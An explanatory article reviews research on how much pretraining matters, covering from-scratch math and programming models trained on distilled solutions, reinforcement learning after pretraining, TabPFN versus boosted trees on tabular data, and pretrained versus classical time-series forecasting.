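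The mathematics test combined four sets of 30 problems, from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and two 2025 rounds of the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). One AIME problem asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Because 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56, which leaves b = 21 and b = 49, so the answer is 70. A 14-billion-parameter model without pretraining found this solution and then checked both bases.

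According to *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), the programming test was LiveCodeBench, which draws on newly published problems from competitive programming sites such as LeetCode and AtCoder. A program must pass a set of tests to count as correct.

Each model attempted every problem ten times. The main score, pass@1, is the average share of correct attempts, so a problem solved in three of ten attempts counts as 0.3. Pass@5 estimates the chance that at least one of five attempts is correct.

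Hassid and colleagues trained separate models for mathematics and programming, each on about 100 billion tokens. The models started with either no pretraining, a short pretraining on 10 billion tokens of general web text, or Qwen-2.5's full pretraining on 18 trillion tokens. The table shows pass@1 for the four mathematics competitions together and for version 6 of LiveCodeBench.

| Parameters | Mathematics, no pretraining | Mathematics, short | Mathematics, full | Programming, no pretraining | Programming, short | Programming, full |
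|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.7 | 18.8 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 30.2 | 47.4 |
| 3 billion | 24.9 | 30.1 | 45.9 | 40.4 | 39.6 | 53.7 |
| 7 billion | 27.1 | 39.2 | 47.9 | 42.9 | 50.2 | 56.0 |
| 14 billion | 29.0 | 42.2 | 44.8 | 48.5 | 52.0 | 57.8 |

Full pretraining raised scores by 14 to 21 points in mathematics and 9 to 14 in programming, so this amount of task data did not erase its advantage. But before it trained on solutions, the fully pretrained 14-billion-parameter model scored at most 4.3 in mathematics and 8.6 in programming, even when the scoring accepted answers in any format.

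### What a short pretraining adds

The short pretraining closed 84% of the gap in mathematics (13.2 of 15.8 points) for the 14-billion-parameter model and 56% of the gap in programming for the 7-billion-parameter model. It increased the number of training tokens by only a tenth, whereas the full pretraining used 180 times as many tokens as the training on solutions.

The 84% probably overstates how much of the gap the short pretraining closed, because the fully pretrained 14-billion-parameter model did worse than the fully pretrained model half its size. If it had matched the smaller model's 47.9, the short pretraining would have closed 70% of the gap. The measured remaining gap of 2.6 points is also only about three of the 120 problems, so the true gap could easily be larger or smaller.

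One possible reason for the weak result is the learning rate. Hassid and colleagues used the same peak rate for every model, six times the rate used in *OpenCodeReasoning-II* (Ahmad, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) to fine-tune Qwen-2.5 models on the same programming data. High rates can damage pretrained weights. This could have happened in mathematics, but there is no sign of it in programming, where the fully pretrained models scored about as well as Ahmad and colleagues' models on a similar set of problems.

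The 1.5-billion-parameter model is an exception, because the short pretraining lowered its mathematics score from 24.7 to 18.8. Its scores also fell on both versions of LiveCodeBench and on MATH-500, an easier mathematics test, so noise in one test can't explain the pattern. Ossification is an unlikely cause, since 1,800 times as much pretraining raised the mathematics score to 38.8. The mathematics and programming models of this size apparently started from the same short pretraining run, so a single poor run could explain all four drops. Hassid and colleagues do not explain the exception.

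They suggest that the short pretraining helps the larger models by giving them better starting weights and basic language skills, not knowledge of mathematics or code. The mathematics scores fit this idea. Without pretraining, a model nine times larger scored only 4.3 points higher, but with the short pretraining it scored 23.4 points higher. The larger networks apparently had capacity they could not use when starting from random weights. However, general web text includes some pages about mathematics and programming, so the experiment can't rule out that such knowledge also helped.

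### Why training from scratch worked at all

The form of the task data explains much of the result. A review's label is a single star rating, but a worked solution can run to thousands of tokens, and the model learns to predict each one. Millions of solutions contain enough English for a model to learn the language along with the mathematics.

This kind of training closely resembles pretraining. Both use next-token prediction, and 100 billion tokens is not far below the 131 billion that Isik and colleagues used to pretrain their translation models. The main difference is that all the text here is about the task.

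The 100 billion tokens include repeats. OpenMathReasoning, the mathematics dataset, contains 3.2 million solutions of up to 16,384 tokens each. The dataset therefore has at most about 52 billion tokens, so the models must have trained on each solution about twice or more on average. More varied solutions might have narrowed the gap further.

### Fitting models to the tests

Hassid and colleagues use these results to support a broader argument that the field has returned to ordinary supervised learning, on a very large scale. Around 2018, developers pretrained a model and then fine-tuned it on examples much like those in the test. GPT-3 seemed to make this fine-tuning unnecessary, because it could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Post-training began as a short stage that taught models to follow instructions, but it has since grown to hundreds of billions of tokens.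 When a new benchmark appears, developers collect or generate similar problems, train on them, and often reach high scores within about a year.

They argue that if post-training only unlocks abilities acquired in pretraining, as the opposing view holds, a model without pretraining should fail completely. If post-training instead fits the model to the kind of problem in the test, a model without pretraining should do reasonably well, and it did.

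The way developers built the mathematics data supports this argument. In *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025) created OpenMathReasoning to win a competition whose problems each have a single numerical answer. They collected 540,000 problems from an online forum, discarded multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, and converted 260,000 proof problems into questions with a definite answer. They tracked their progress on AIME and HMMT problems because these resembled the competition's own.

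Copied test problems don't seem to explain the scores. The developers of both datasets used language models to find and remove questions that closely resembled benchmark problems. One of the four tests, HMMT's November 2025 round, is a stricter check because it took place months after Moshkov and colleagues described their data. There, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 25.3 without pretraining, 34.0 with short pretraining and 40.3 with full pretraining. The model trained from scratch had therefore learned methods that worked on new problems, although short pretraining closed less of the gap to full pretraining here, 58%.

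The experiment shows that the solutions contain enough information for a model to learn the task without pretraining. It does not show that a pretrained model learns the task in the same way, since that model may need only a small part of the information.

Results with little task data suggest that a pretrained model needs less of it than a model trained from scratch. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a pretrained model on just 1,000 examples was enough to match o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It explains that the model had already learned to reason during pretraining. It also claims that no amount of post-training can bring out an ability that a model did not acquire in pretraining. The from-scratch models disprove this claim if it is taken literally, because they had no pretraining.

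*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information a model needs to perform a task by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score using the model's weights. This length includes any examples or weight changes stored in the program. For Olmo3-32B, a pretrained model, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) was enough to reach 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Adapting the smaller Olmo3-7B gave a best score of 1.1% when starting from random weights and 67.6% when starting from pretrained ones.

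Vergara-Browne and colleagues' largest training set was only about 4 megabytes, a tiny fraction of what Hassid and colleagues used. The two results are compatible because a model can learn much of the ability from billions of tokens of solutions, but nearly all of it has to come from pretraining when there are only a few megabytes of examples.

### Who wrote the solutions

Pretrained language models generated the solutions to problems written mostly by people. For mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 generated 2.7 million solutions and QwQ-32B the other 0.5 million. Both are reasoning models pretrained on broad text. Forum users had often posted their own solutions, but Moshkov and colleagues kept only the final answers from these, so all the reasoning in the training data came from the two models.

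Moshkov and colleagues had the models write up to 32 solutions for each problem and discarded those that did not reach the expected answer. The expected answer came from the forum for only 190,000 problems. For the other 350,000, they used the models' most common answer.

DeepSeek-R1 also wrote all 2.6 million programming solutions, for about 34,000 problems. QwQ-32B then labeled each solution as right or wrong, but Ahmad and colleagues appear to have kept the wrong ones in the dataset. Hassid and colleagues report using about 2.6 million solutions, so their models probably learned from many faulty programs.

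The models without pretraining therefore gained some of its benefits through their data. This is distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's output, as in self-training for object detection. The Icelandic translation models trained partly on ALMA's output also relied on pretraining indirectly, but the dependence is stronger here because the teachers supplied every step of every solution.

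In Ahmad and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 solved 65.6% of a recent set of LiveCodeBench problems. The 14-billion-parameter student without pretraining scored 51.0 on version 5 of the benchmark, and the fully pretrained one scored 60.3. The problem sets differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a student can learn much of the teacher's ability from worked solutions alone.

The experiment still fairly measures what the student's own pretraining adds once such solutions exist, but it does not show that the field could have reached these scores without pretraining any model. To test that, researchers would need millions of detailed solutions from people, or from models that had themselves learned without broad text. The student also avoids 18 trillion tokens of pretraining only because someone has already paid to pretrain and run the teacher, although many students can share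 that cost.

### Narrow skills

The models learned the task they trained on but showed no measurable transfer between mathematics and programming. All models trained on programming scored between 0.0 and 0.1 on MATH-500, and all those trained on mathematics scored between 0.0 and 0.4 on LiveCodeBench. Full pretraining did not help. Hassid and colleagues conclude that training on one kind of problem alone does not produce general reasoning.

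The required answer format may explain part of this. Before any training on solutions, the fully pretrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 61.8 on MATH-500 when answers in any format counted, but only 4.2 when the final answer had to be in a marked box. After training on programming, the same model scored 0.1 under the strict rule. It may have lost mathematical ability, but it may also have answered every question with a program, which would score zero under that rule. Hassid and colleagues report scores under the looser rule only for models not trained on solutions. They also note that developers usually mix several kinds of task in post-training, which might preserve or transfer skills better.

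Competition problems also favour training from scratch because they require little knowledge of the world. An AIME problem needs definitions, a limited set of theorems and careful reasoning, all of which recur throughout the solutions. Hassid and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, would be a better test of factual knowledge, because mathematics solutions would teach a model very little of the chemistry and biology it covers. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) notes that GPQA is especially hard for small models because it relies on knowledge stored in their weights.

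The scores without pretraining are also low by 2026 standards. The same paper reports 83.3 on AIME 2025 for a distilled model with 4 billion parameters. On those problems, the 14-billion-parameter model of Hassid and colleagues scored 30.3 without pretraining and 47.0 with it. Their experiment therefore measures pretraining's advantage at scores that much smaller models have since passed, and the advantage could be different at higher scores.

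### Whether reinforcement learning needs pretraining

In reinforcement learning on mathematics, a model writes its own solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A network with random weights produces gibberish, so it would almost never earn a reward to learn from. For this reason, Hassid and colleagues say that reinforcement learning needs a pretrained model, and that pretraining therefore remains critical.

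It strictly needs only a model that sometimes succeeds. After training on solutions, their 14-billion-parameter model without pretraining got 29% of its mathematics answers right, which should be enough to begin. They did not try this, but other experiments suggest that training on broad text is not essential.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained 100-million-parameter models from random weights using only artificial arithmetic problems. Reinforcement learning then helped the models solve problems with more steps than any they had seen, as long as the practice problems were only slightly too hard for them. Zhang and colleagues call the first stage pretraining, but it used only data from the task.

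They also varied that first stage while keeping the reinforcement learning fixed. The problems posed the same kinds of calculation in different settings, such as a zoo or a school. When a setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the initial data, reinforcement learning failed to extend the models' skills to it. At 1%, it succeeded even on 20-step problems, although the initial examples in that setting had only two steps.

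### Varying pretraining while fixing what follows

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics, and applied the same reinforcement learning to copies saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the score on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%, but some runs that started from copies with 4 to 10 billion tokens did not improve. From 10 billion tokens onwards, reinforcement learning alone did as well as the usual method of training on worked solutions and then applying reinforcement learning.

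An early start can also appear to fail when it has partly worked. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes models that learned to multiply correctly but kept writing after giving the answer, so the test marked them wrong.

Reinforcement learning helped Bansal and colleagues' model less on harder competition problems. Making the model four times larger improved its scores but not the gain from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning increased that gain substantially. The match between the pretraining data and the task therefore mattered most.

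Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured the relationship more precisely with chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then trained them on chess puzzles, first with worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. The share of puzzles solved on the first attempt followed

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C / C₀)

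where L is the model's loss after pretraining, N is its number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. A lower L gives a higher f(L), so better pretrained models score higher at the reference amount. The slope g also increases with T, so longer pretraining makes each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning worth more.

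Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics, using copies of a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens. According to the formula, more reinforcement learning widens the gap between well pretrained and poorly pretrained models, but the formula holds only while the models are far from the maximum score. On easy puzzles, the strongest models had little room left to improve, and their slopes flattened.

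This is nearly the opposite of what happened with worked solutions, where the models without pretraining started far behind but caught up quickly over the first 20,000 of 50,000 training steps. The difference is probably because a worked solution can show a model a method it would never have found, whereas reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already produces at least occasionally. A better pretrained model finds more correct solutions, so it has more to learn from.

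Neither experiment cleanly isolates the effect of broad pretraining. For Shen and colleagues' mathematics models, 70% of the pretraining text came from mathematical web pages, so longer pretraining also meant more task-related data.

The same problem affects *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025), which seems at first to contradict Hassid and colleagues. Akter and colleagues pretrained models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. For some models, a fifth of those tokens were questions with reasoned answers. All the models then received the same kinds of post-training. The models that had seen reasoning data early finished 19% ahead on the hardest benchmarks, and additional fine-tuning did not let the other model catch up.

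But a fifth of a trillion tokens is 200 billion, twice as much as Hassid and colleagues used in all their training on solutions. The leading models had therefore seen far more task-like data, and the trailing model also had a trillion tokens of pretraining. The result is good evidence for introducing task data early, but it does not show how much general text contributes. Sedova and colleagues also found support for introducing task data early, using music and proofs.

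## Predicting from tables as the break-even point moves

The leading pretrained models for tables learn mostly from artificial data, whereas the pretrained models described so far learned mostly from text or photographs made by people. Even so, the table models now often beat the specialist models that dominated this field for years.

In a typical table, each row is a case and each column a property. A lender's table might have one row per loan, with columns for the borrower's income, debts and missed payments, and a last column recording whether the borrower defaulted. The task is to predict that last column for new applicants. Columns mean different things in different tables, which long made it hard to apply what a model learned from one table to another.

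The usual tool has been gradient-boosted trees, trained from scratch on each table. A decision tree sorts rows with a series of questions, such as whether income exceeds 30,000, and gives the same prediction to all rows that end up together. Boosting adds trees one at a time, training each to correct the errors of the earlier ones. If a house sold for 300,000 and the trees so far predict 250,000, the next tree trains on the 50,000 error and typically removes a small part of it. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the best-known versions.

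Their main pretrained rival is TabPFN, a family of transformers that the company Prior Labs now develops.

### How TabPFN uses a new table

Prior Labs pretrains TabPFN on artificial tables. Its technical report *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes how a program generates them. The program draws a random diagram of causes and effects, fills the starting points with random numbers, and calculates every other variable from its causes using randomly chosen formulas and some noise. It then selects some variables as columns and one as the target. TabPFN trains on millions of these tables, predicting hidden target values in each.

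The lender gives the finished model all the past loans together with the new applications. TabPFN then predicts the new outcomes in one pass, without changing its weights. It reads the task data without training on it, so this differs from both fine-tuning and the zero-shot use in the shop example. Because the model reads that data, its error falls as the table grows instead of staying flat.

Let φ stand for the mechanism that produced a table, D for the labelled rows and x for a new row. The ideal prediction of the target y is

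p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) × p(φ | D) dφ

The ideal prediction is an average over all the mechanisms the program might have drawn, weighted by how plausible the labelled rows make each one. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues explain in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) that a large enough network with unlimited pretraining would reach this ideal.

The formula also suggests why pretraining should help less as the number of loans grows. Expectations from the artificial tables help a lot with 50 loans, because many mechanisms remain plausible, but 500,000 loans are enough to mostly determine which mechanism is right. If the real mechanism resembles nothing in the artificial tables, pretraining could even make predictions worse in a way that more rows don't fully correct.

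A copy of TabPFN with random weights would produce only noise when used this way. Researchers therefore compare TabPFN with specialist models of other designs, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

### From 1,000 rows to a million

The table shows the largest datasets on which each main release led, according to the developers' own accounts, *TabPFN-3* and Prior Labs' *Introducing Scaling Mode for TabPFN*.

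| Release | Date | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 2023 | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN v2 | January 2025 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 200 |

Each of these limits marks the largest size at which the developers had evidence of a lead, not a break-even point, and trees may or may not win beyond it. The limits are also approximate. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes a model built for 50,000 rows that also did well on benchmarks with up to 100,000. Prior Labs later listed an intermediate release, TabPFN-2.6, at 100,000 rows as well, but described it in the model card as untested above 50,000.

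Processing a large table is also easier than outperforming tree-based models on it. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that a new Prior Labs model supported 10 million rows. Five months later, the company claimed a lead over trees at 1 million rows.

### Cheaper inputs and better pretraining

Much of the increase came from reducing the computation needed for long inputs. TabPFN v1 treated each row as one token and compared every row with every other, so its computation grew with the square of the number of rows. Version 2 gave each cell its own representation and alternated between comparing cells within a row and within a column. This improved predictions, but the computation needed to compare rows now grew with the number of columns too.

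TabPFN-3 first condenses each row into a fixed-length list of numbers, however many columns the table has, and then compares whole rows. For 100,000 rows and 200 columns, this takes about 10 billion comparisons per layer. TabPFN-2.5, which handles columns in groups of three, would need about 670 billion. TabPFN-3 also processes the rows in chunks while condensing them, which cuts peak memory about fivefold for the largest tables. The number of comparisons still grows quadratically with the number of rows, so ten times as many rows require a hundred times as many.

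Condensing rows can lose information when a table has both many rows and many columns, which is why the million-row claim covers only 200 columns. With 2,000 columns, the claimed limit is 100,000 rows. TabPFN-3 uses a small tree model to choose which columns to read when a table has more than 100,000 rows and too many columns to read at once.

Pretraining improved as well. The artificial tables used to pretrain TabPFN-3 include more kinds of causal diagram, spatial patterns, changes over time, and tasks in which the test rows differ systematically from the training rows. The classification model also grew from 11 million to 53 million parameters.

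Results on small tables show that needing less compute to process inputs is only part of the explanation. On tables within version 2's limits, TabPFN-2.5 often did much better than version 2 and never much worse. But TabPFN-2.5 was also a deeper network, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining either. Prior Labs ran a cleaner test by training TabPFN-2.5 further on 43 real tables, which improved its classification results. Baesens and colleagues saw little sign of a similar benefit on credit data, where version 2 and its real-data variant both ranked near the middle.

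Better pretraining probably raised accuracy on tables of all sizes, while more efficient processing let the model use larger tables in full. A model limited to 10,000 rows can use only 1% of a million-row table, whereas boosted trees can learn from all of it.

Rival tabular foundation models differ in design and pretraining data. TabICL introduced the row-condensing design that TabPFN-3 adopted, and its successor, TabICLv2, also handles a million rows. TabDPT, pretrained on real tables, retrieves only the training rows most similar to each new row, which removes the limit on table size but makes large batches of predictions slow. Mitra was pretrained on a mixture of artificial tables, some generated by trees. It was the worst of 27 methods at predicting loan losses in the tests by Baesens and colleagues, so pretraining does not guarantee good results.

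### The developers' test on large tables

Prior Labs tested TabPFN-3 on 13 datasets with 100,000 to 1 million training rows and up to 200 columns. Nine were classification tasks. The other four required numerical predictions, and the test rows came from a later period than the training rows. Prior Labs compared TabPFN-3 with TabICLv2 and the three kinds of boosted trees, both with default settings and after eight hours of tuning. TabPFN-3 had the highest average score on both kinds of task.

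The developers then varied the amount of training data on the four datasets that reached a million rows, one for classification and three for numerical prediction. They trained on subsets of 100,000, 250,000, 500,000 and 1 million rows, three times at each size, and kept the test rows fixed. TabPFN-3 had the highest average score at every size, so they found no break-even point with trees on these datasets.

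The scores are normalised to a common scale across datasets, so they show which method led but not whether its lead was large enough to matter. A lead averaged over four datasets can also hide a loss on one of them. The developers chose the 13 datasets themselves, but TabPFN-3 again had the best average rank on 14 large datasets from TALENT, a public benchmark, which makes it less likely that its lead depended on their choice. The main test did not include a strong neural network trained from scratch, and other results suggest that this omission was important.

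### Changing the number of loans

Baesens and colleagues, mostly university researchers, provide independent evidence from smaller tables. They used 14 datasets to predict whether borrowers would default and 7 to predict what share of a defaulted loan the lender would lose.

The measure for default predictions was AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Guessing scores 0.5. The measure for losses was R², the share of the variation between loans that the predictions explain. TabPFN-3 came first on both tasks, with an average AUC of 0.764 and an R² of 0.537. Tuned CatBoost, the best specialist, scored 0.750 and 0.487.

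A second experiment repeatedly shrank nine of the default datasets and four of the loss datasets. This is a better way to study the effect of size than comparing small datasets with large ones that differ in other ways. The table shows average scores, and its loan counts include the loans held back for validation and testing.

| Task | Loans | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | TabPFN-3's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
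| Default (AUC) | 750 | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.023 |
| Default (AUC) | 30,000 | 0.763 | 0.754 | 0.009 |
| Losses (R²) | 130 | 0.449 | 0.325 | 0.124 |
| Losses (R²) | 4,600 | 0.576 | 0.550 | 0.026 |

The pretrained model's lead over CatBoost shrank by more than half in predicting loan defaults and by almost four-fifths in predicting losses, but CatBoost never caught up. CatBoost ran with its default settings, so tuning might have closed part of the remaining gap. The experiment's 30,000 loans are too few to tell whether enough data would eliminate the lead or the pretrained model would always keep a slightly lower error.

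The number of defaults seems to matter as well as the number of loans. When Baesens and colleagues removed defaulters from six large datasets until the default rate fell from 15% to 0.25%, TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost grew from about 0.012 to 0.035. A table with many rows can still contain little information about a rare outcome, in which case it behaves somewhat like a small table.

A lender would also care about the predicted default rate, which AUC doesn't measure. TabPFN-3 underestimated the average default rate in all 14 datasets, by a mean of 1.4 percentage points. CatBoost overestimated it by an average of 1.3 points, and logistic regression, a much simpler method, was almost exactly right. Lenders can correct such errors afterwards, but a bank that used TabPFN-3's raw probabilities would set aside too little money for losses.

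### Evidence across many datasets

The largest comparison, *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), collected 3,030 datasets and ran TabPFN v2, an older release, on 1,815 of them. TabPFN scored highest on 34.5% of those, neural networks trained from scratch on 33.9%, and boosted trees on 31.6%. This near-tie understates TabPFN's performance, because it was a single model competing with the best of three neural networks and the best of three tree methods. It also had the best average rank. However, none of the models was tuned, and tuning usually helps the neural networks and trees.

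TabPFN won on datasets that averaged 2,773 rows, compared with 6,144 for trees and 8,260 for neural networks. Trees did relatively well when columns were skewed, as incomes are when a few people earn far more than everyone else. A tree only splits data by whether a value is above a threshold, so how extreme the value is makes little difference.

With newer models, the number of rows is less informative, at least for tables of moderate size. In *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) examined hundreds of dataset properties on the 51 datasets of TabArena, a benchmark with tables of up to 100,000 rows. Only one property, a measure of how evenly information was spread across the columns, was reliably associated with whether foundation models beat other methods, and it did not help predict the winner on a dataset left out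 of the analysis. With only 51 datasets, however, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of row count.

### Where models trained from scratch still win

*Beyond IID* (2026) reports much weaker results for TabPFN-3 on very large tables than Prior Labs found. It compares foundation models with tuned ensembles of specialists on 142 datasets. At least one foundation model clearly won on half of the datasets, and at least one matched the best specialist on another fifth. But on the 22 datasets with more than 100,000 training rows, both TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 fell far behind.

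Large datasets often have other awkward properties, so the researchers estimated the effect of each property while holding the rest constant. Having more than 100,000 rows worsened the best foundation model's rank by 8 places out of 28. Below that size, they found no significant differences between tables of hundreds, thousands and tens of thousands of rows. The drop may not begin exactly at 100,000 rows, since that was the boundary between two of their size categories.

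Some of the researchers work for Prior Labs and helped build TabPFN-3, so this evidence is not independent. But they would benefit from the opposite result, which makes this one more credible.

The results may disagree partly because different competing methods were tested. RealMLP, a neural network trained from scratch, did best on the large datasets but was missing from Prior Labs' main test. Its absence can't be the whole explanation, because boosted trees also did well on these datasets. The number of columns is another likely reason. Prior Labs claimed a lead at a million rows only for tables with up to 200 columns, but roughly a third of the large datasets have more than that, and one has nearly 1,000. Neither set of results tests these explanations.

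The break-even point therefore depends heavily on the table and the competing model. Against default CatBoost on credit data, it lies above 30,000 loans, if it exists at all. On wider tables and against well-tuned ensembles, it may be around 100,000 rows. That estimate also makes the thousandfold rise in the developers' limits a poor basis for projecting the break-even point.

Once *Beyond IID* accounted for dataset size, foundation models had no disadvantage on data that change over time, as when a shop trains on last year's sales to predict next month's. Specialists led on these datasets before the adjustment, but 57% of the datasets were very large, compared with 8% of the others.

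Predicting for new groups was a more persistent problem. For example, a model trained on patients from some hospitals may have to make predictions for patients at another, which may differ in ways that the training data does not show. The best foundation model ranked about 6 places worse on such tasks, even after accounting for dataset size. But there were only 18 of these datasets, and the way the researchers prepared them put TabPFN-2.6 at a disadvantage.

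Trees also keep a clear advantage in the cost of each prediction. In the same tests, tuned CatBoost took 0.2 seconds to make 1,000 predictions on ordinary processors, while TabPFN-2.6 took 2.4 seconds on a powerful GPU. Preparing the model reverses the comparison. Tuning and training CatBoost took 426 seconds per 1,000 training rows, compared with 25 for TabPFN-2.6, which needs no tuning. By these figures, CatBoost takes less total time once a user makes more than

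(426 − 25) / (2.4 − 0.2) ≈ 180

predictions per training row. For a table with 10,000 rows, that is about 1.8 million predictions. Because GPU time costs more, CatBoost would become cheaper sooner than this. A hospital analysing one study may never reach that point, while a payment company checking every transaction for fraud could pass it quickly.

Prior Labs has made prediction faster in two ways. TabPFN-3 can store its calculations for the training rows and reuse them, so each prediction takes 0.1 to 3 milliseconds on a high-end GPU, excluding the effect of the eight-model ensemble it uses by default. The company can also distil TabPFN into a small neural network or a set of trees that imitates it on one table and runs in under a millisecond on an ordinary processor. Creditplus, a bank that must run its credit decisions on such processors, plans to use distilled models for car loans. A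 lender that chooses distilled trees would get a specialist's speed and most of the pretrained model's accuracy.

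## Forecasting time series on thirty datasets

Researchers have to piece together the break-even point for tables from several benchmarks, but Jerome and Simon measured it directly for forecasting in July 2026. They trained classical forecasting methods on growing shares of 30 datasets and compared them with pretrained models at each size.

A time series is a set of measurements taken at regular intervals, such as a household's hourly electricity use. Pretrained forecasting models, often called time-series foundation models, learn from large collections of series on subjects such as weather, traffic and sales. They can then forecast an unfamiliar series without further training. *Chronos* (2024) describes one that closely follows the design of a language model. The model divides possible values into about 4,000 narrow ranges, treats each range as a token and predicts the next token. Its training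 data contained about 84 billion observations from 28 datasets, along with artificial series.

Jerome and Simon tested two sizes of a faster successor, Chronos-Bolt, three sizes of a model called Moirai, and the much smaller Lag-Llama. They compared these with four classical methods:

- Naive repeats the last seasonal cycle, so an hourly forecast usually copies the day before.
- ETS (exponential smoothing) averages past values, giving recent ones more weight, and can add a trend and a seasonal pattern.
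- ARIMA predicts each value from a weighted sum of recent values and recent forecast errors.
- XGBoost, the boosted trees from the previous section, uses recent values and calendar positions as its columns.

### Sixteen lasting leads and fourteen break-even points

The score is the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE:

MASE = average error of the forecast ÷ average error of repeating the last cycle

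The denominator comes from the full training period and is the same for every method. If copying the value from 24 hours earlier missed by an average of 100 watts during training, a forecast that misses by 37 watts scores 0.37. Lower is better, but the difficulty of scoring 1 varies because the test period can be more or less volatile than the training period.

Jerome and Simon used the first 60% of each series for training and the last 20% for testing. They trained the classical methods on the most recent 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the training part. They used the pretrained models zero-shot.

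On 16 datasets, the best pretrained model beat every classical method at every training size. On 6, a classical method won with at most 5% of the training data. On the other 8, classical methods needed between 20% and 100% of the data to win, though on two of these the pretrained model was ahead again at full data. The table shows four examples, with classical scores at full training data.

| Dataset | Training points | Best pretrained model | Best classical method | First classical win |
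|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian (hourly) | 13,355 | 0.381 | 1.291 (XGBoost) | none |
| Electricity (hourly) | 15,782 | 0.369 | 0.454 (Naive) | none |
| Wind-Farms (every minute) | 316,224 | 0.269 | 0.230 (ARIMA) | 6,324 points |
| M3-Monthly | 49 | 2.061 | 0.602 (ARIMA) | 24 points |

On Pedestrian, which counts people walking in Melbourne, the pretrained model's error was 70% lower than XGBoost's. On Electricity, it was only 19% lower than the error from copying the last cycle. Some of the 16 leads were much smaller, such as the 0.4% margin on a series of daily births in the United States.

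Both Wind-Farms scores are low because copying yesterday's wind is such a poor forecast. ARIMA's error was 14% below the pretrained model's.

Classical models win by the widest margin on M3-Monthly, an average of many economic and business series, but this is weak evidence because the series has only 83 months, which leaves room for just one forecast window in the test part. Three other datasets among the 8 with later break-even points also have room for only one window. For the longer series, Jerome and Simon averaged the error over five windows, which is still only 120 hours of forecasts on Pedestrian.

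### Why smooth series favour simple methods

The six datasets with early break-even points are mostly smooth and persistent, with each value close to the one before. Jerome and Simon measured this with a noise ratio, the standard deviation of the step-to-step changes divided by the standard deviation of the series itself. The median ratio was 0.05 for the early group, 0.25 for the group where pretrained models always led, and 0.44 for the late group. They had expected noisy series to break even early instead, because pretraining would have nothing to transfer to them.

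An idealised case helps to explain the pattern. In a random walk, each value is the previous one plus an unpredictable step:

next value = current value + random step

The best forecast is the current value, and neither more training data nor pretraining can improve on it. Real wind power is a little more predictable than this, but ARIMA can capture most of the useful information in the recent past by estimating only a few weights. A pretrained model has to infer from the history that this simple rule applies, and any other pattern it projects adds error.

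Smoothness alone does not determine which method forecasts better, though. ETTm2, a series of oil temperatures from an electrical transformer, has a noise ratio of 0.04, yet the pretrained model's error on it was 33% lower than the best classical method's.

Jerome and Simon also tried to predict each dataset's group from four easily computed features: its length, seasonal strength, noise ratio and average autocorrelation (how strongly values resemble earlier ones). They used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and tested it on each dataset after training it on the other 29. It was right for 40.0% of datasets, while always guessing the largest group would have been right for 53.3%. Thirty datasets are too few to rule out a useful predictor, but this one is not reliable.

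Jerome and Simon offer one rule. If a series has fewer than 700 training points and at least slight seasonality, a forecaster with only part of its history should start with a zero-shot pretrained model. The rule covers 10 datasets, and no classical method won on any of them with less than 20% of the training data. On 6 of the 10, however, training sets that small were too short to run any classical method. Only the other four datasets test the rule, and Jerome and Simon chose the threshold after seeing the results.

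### What the training sizes really varied

The break-even point of 6,324 training points on Wind-Farms is misleading. It is 2% of the training data, the smallest share Jerome and Simon tried, and ARIMA used only the latest 200 of those points. They limited both ARIMA and ETS to 200 points to keep the computation manageable. On 10 of the 14 datasets with a break-even point, a classical method already won at the smallest tested size on which it could run, so the true break-even points there may be lower.

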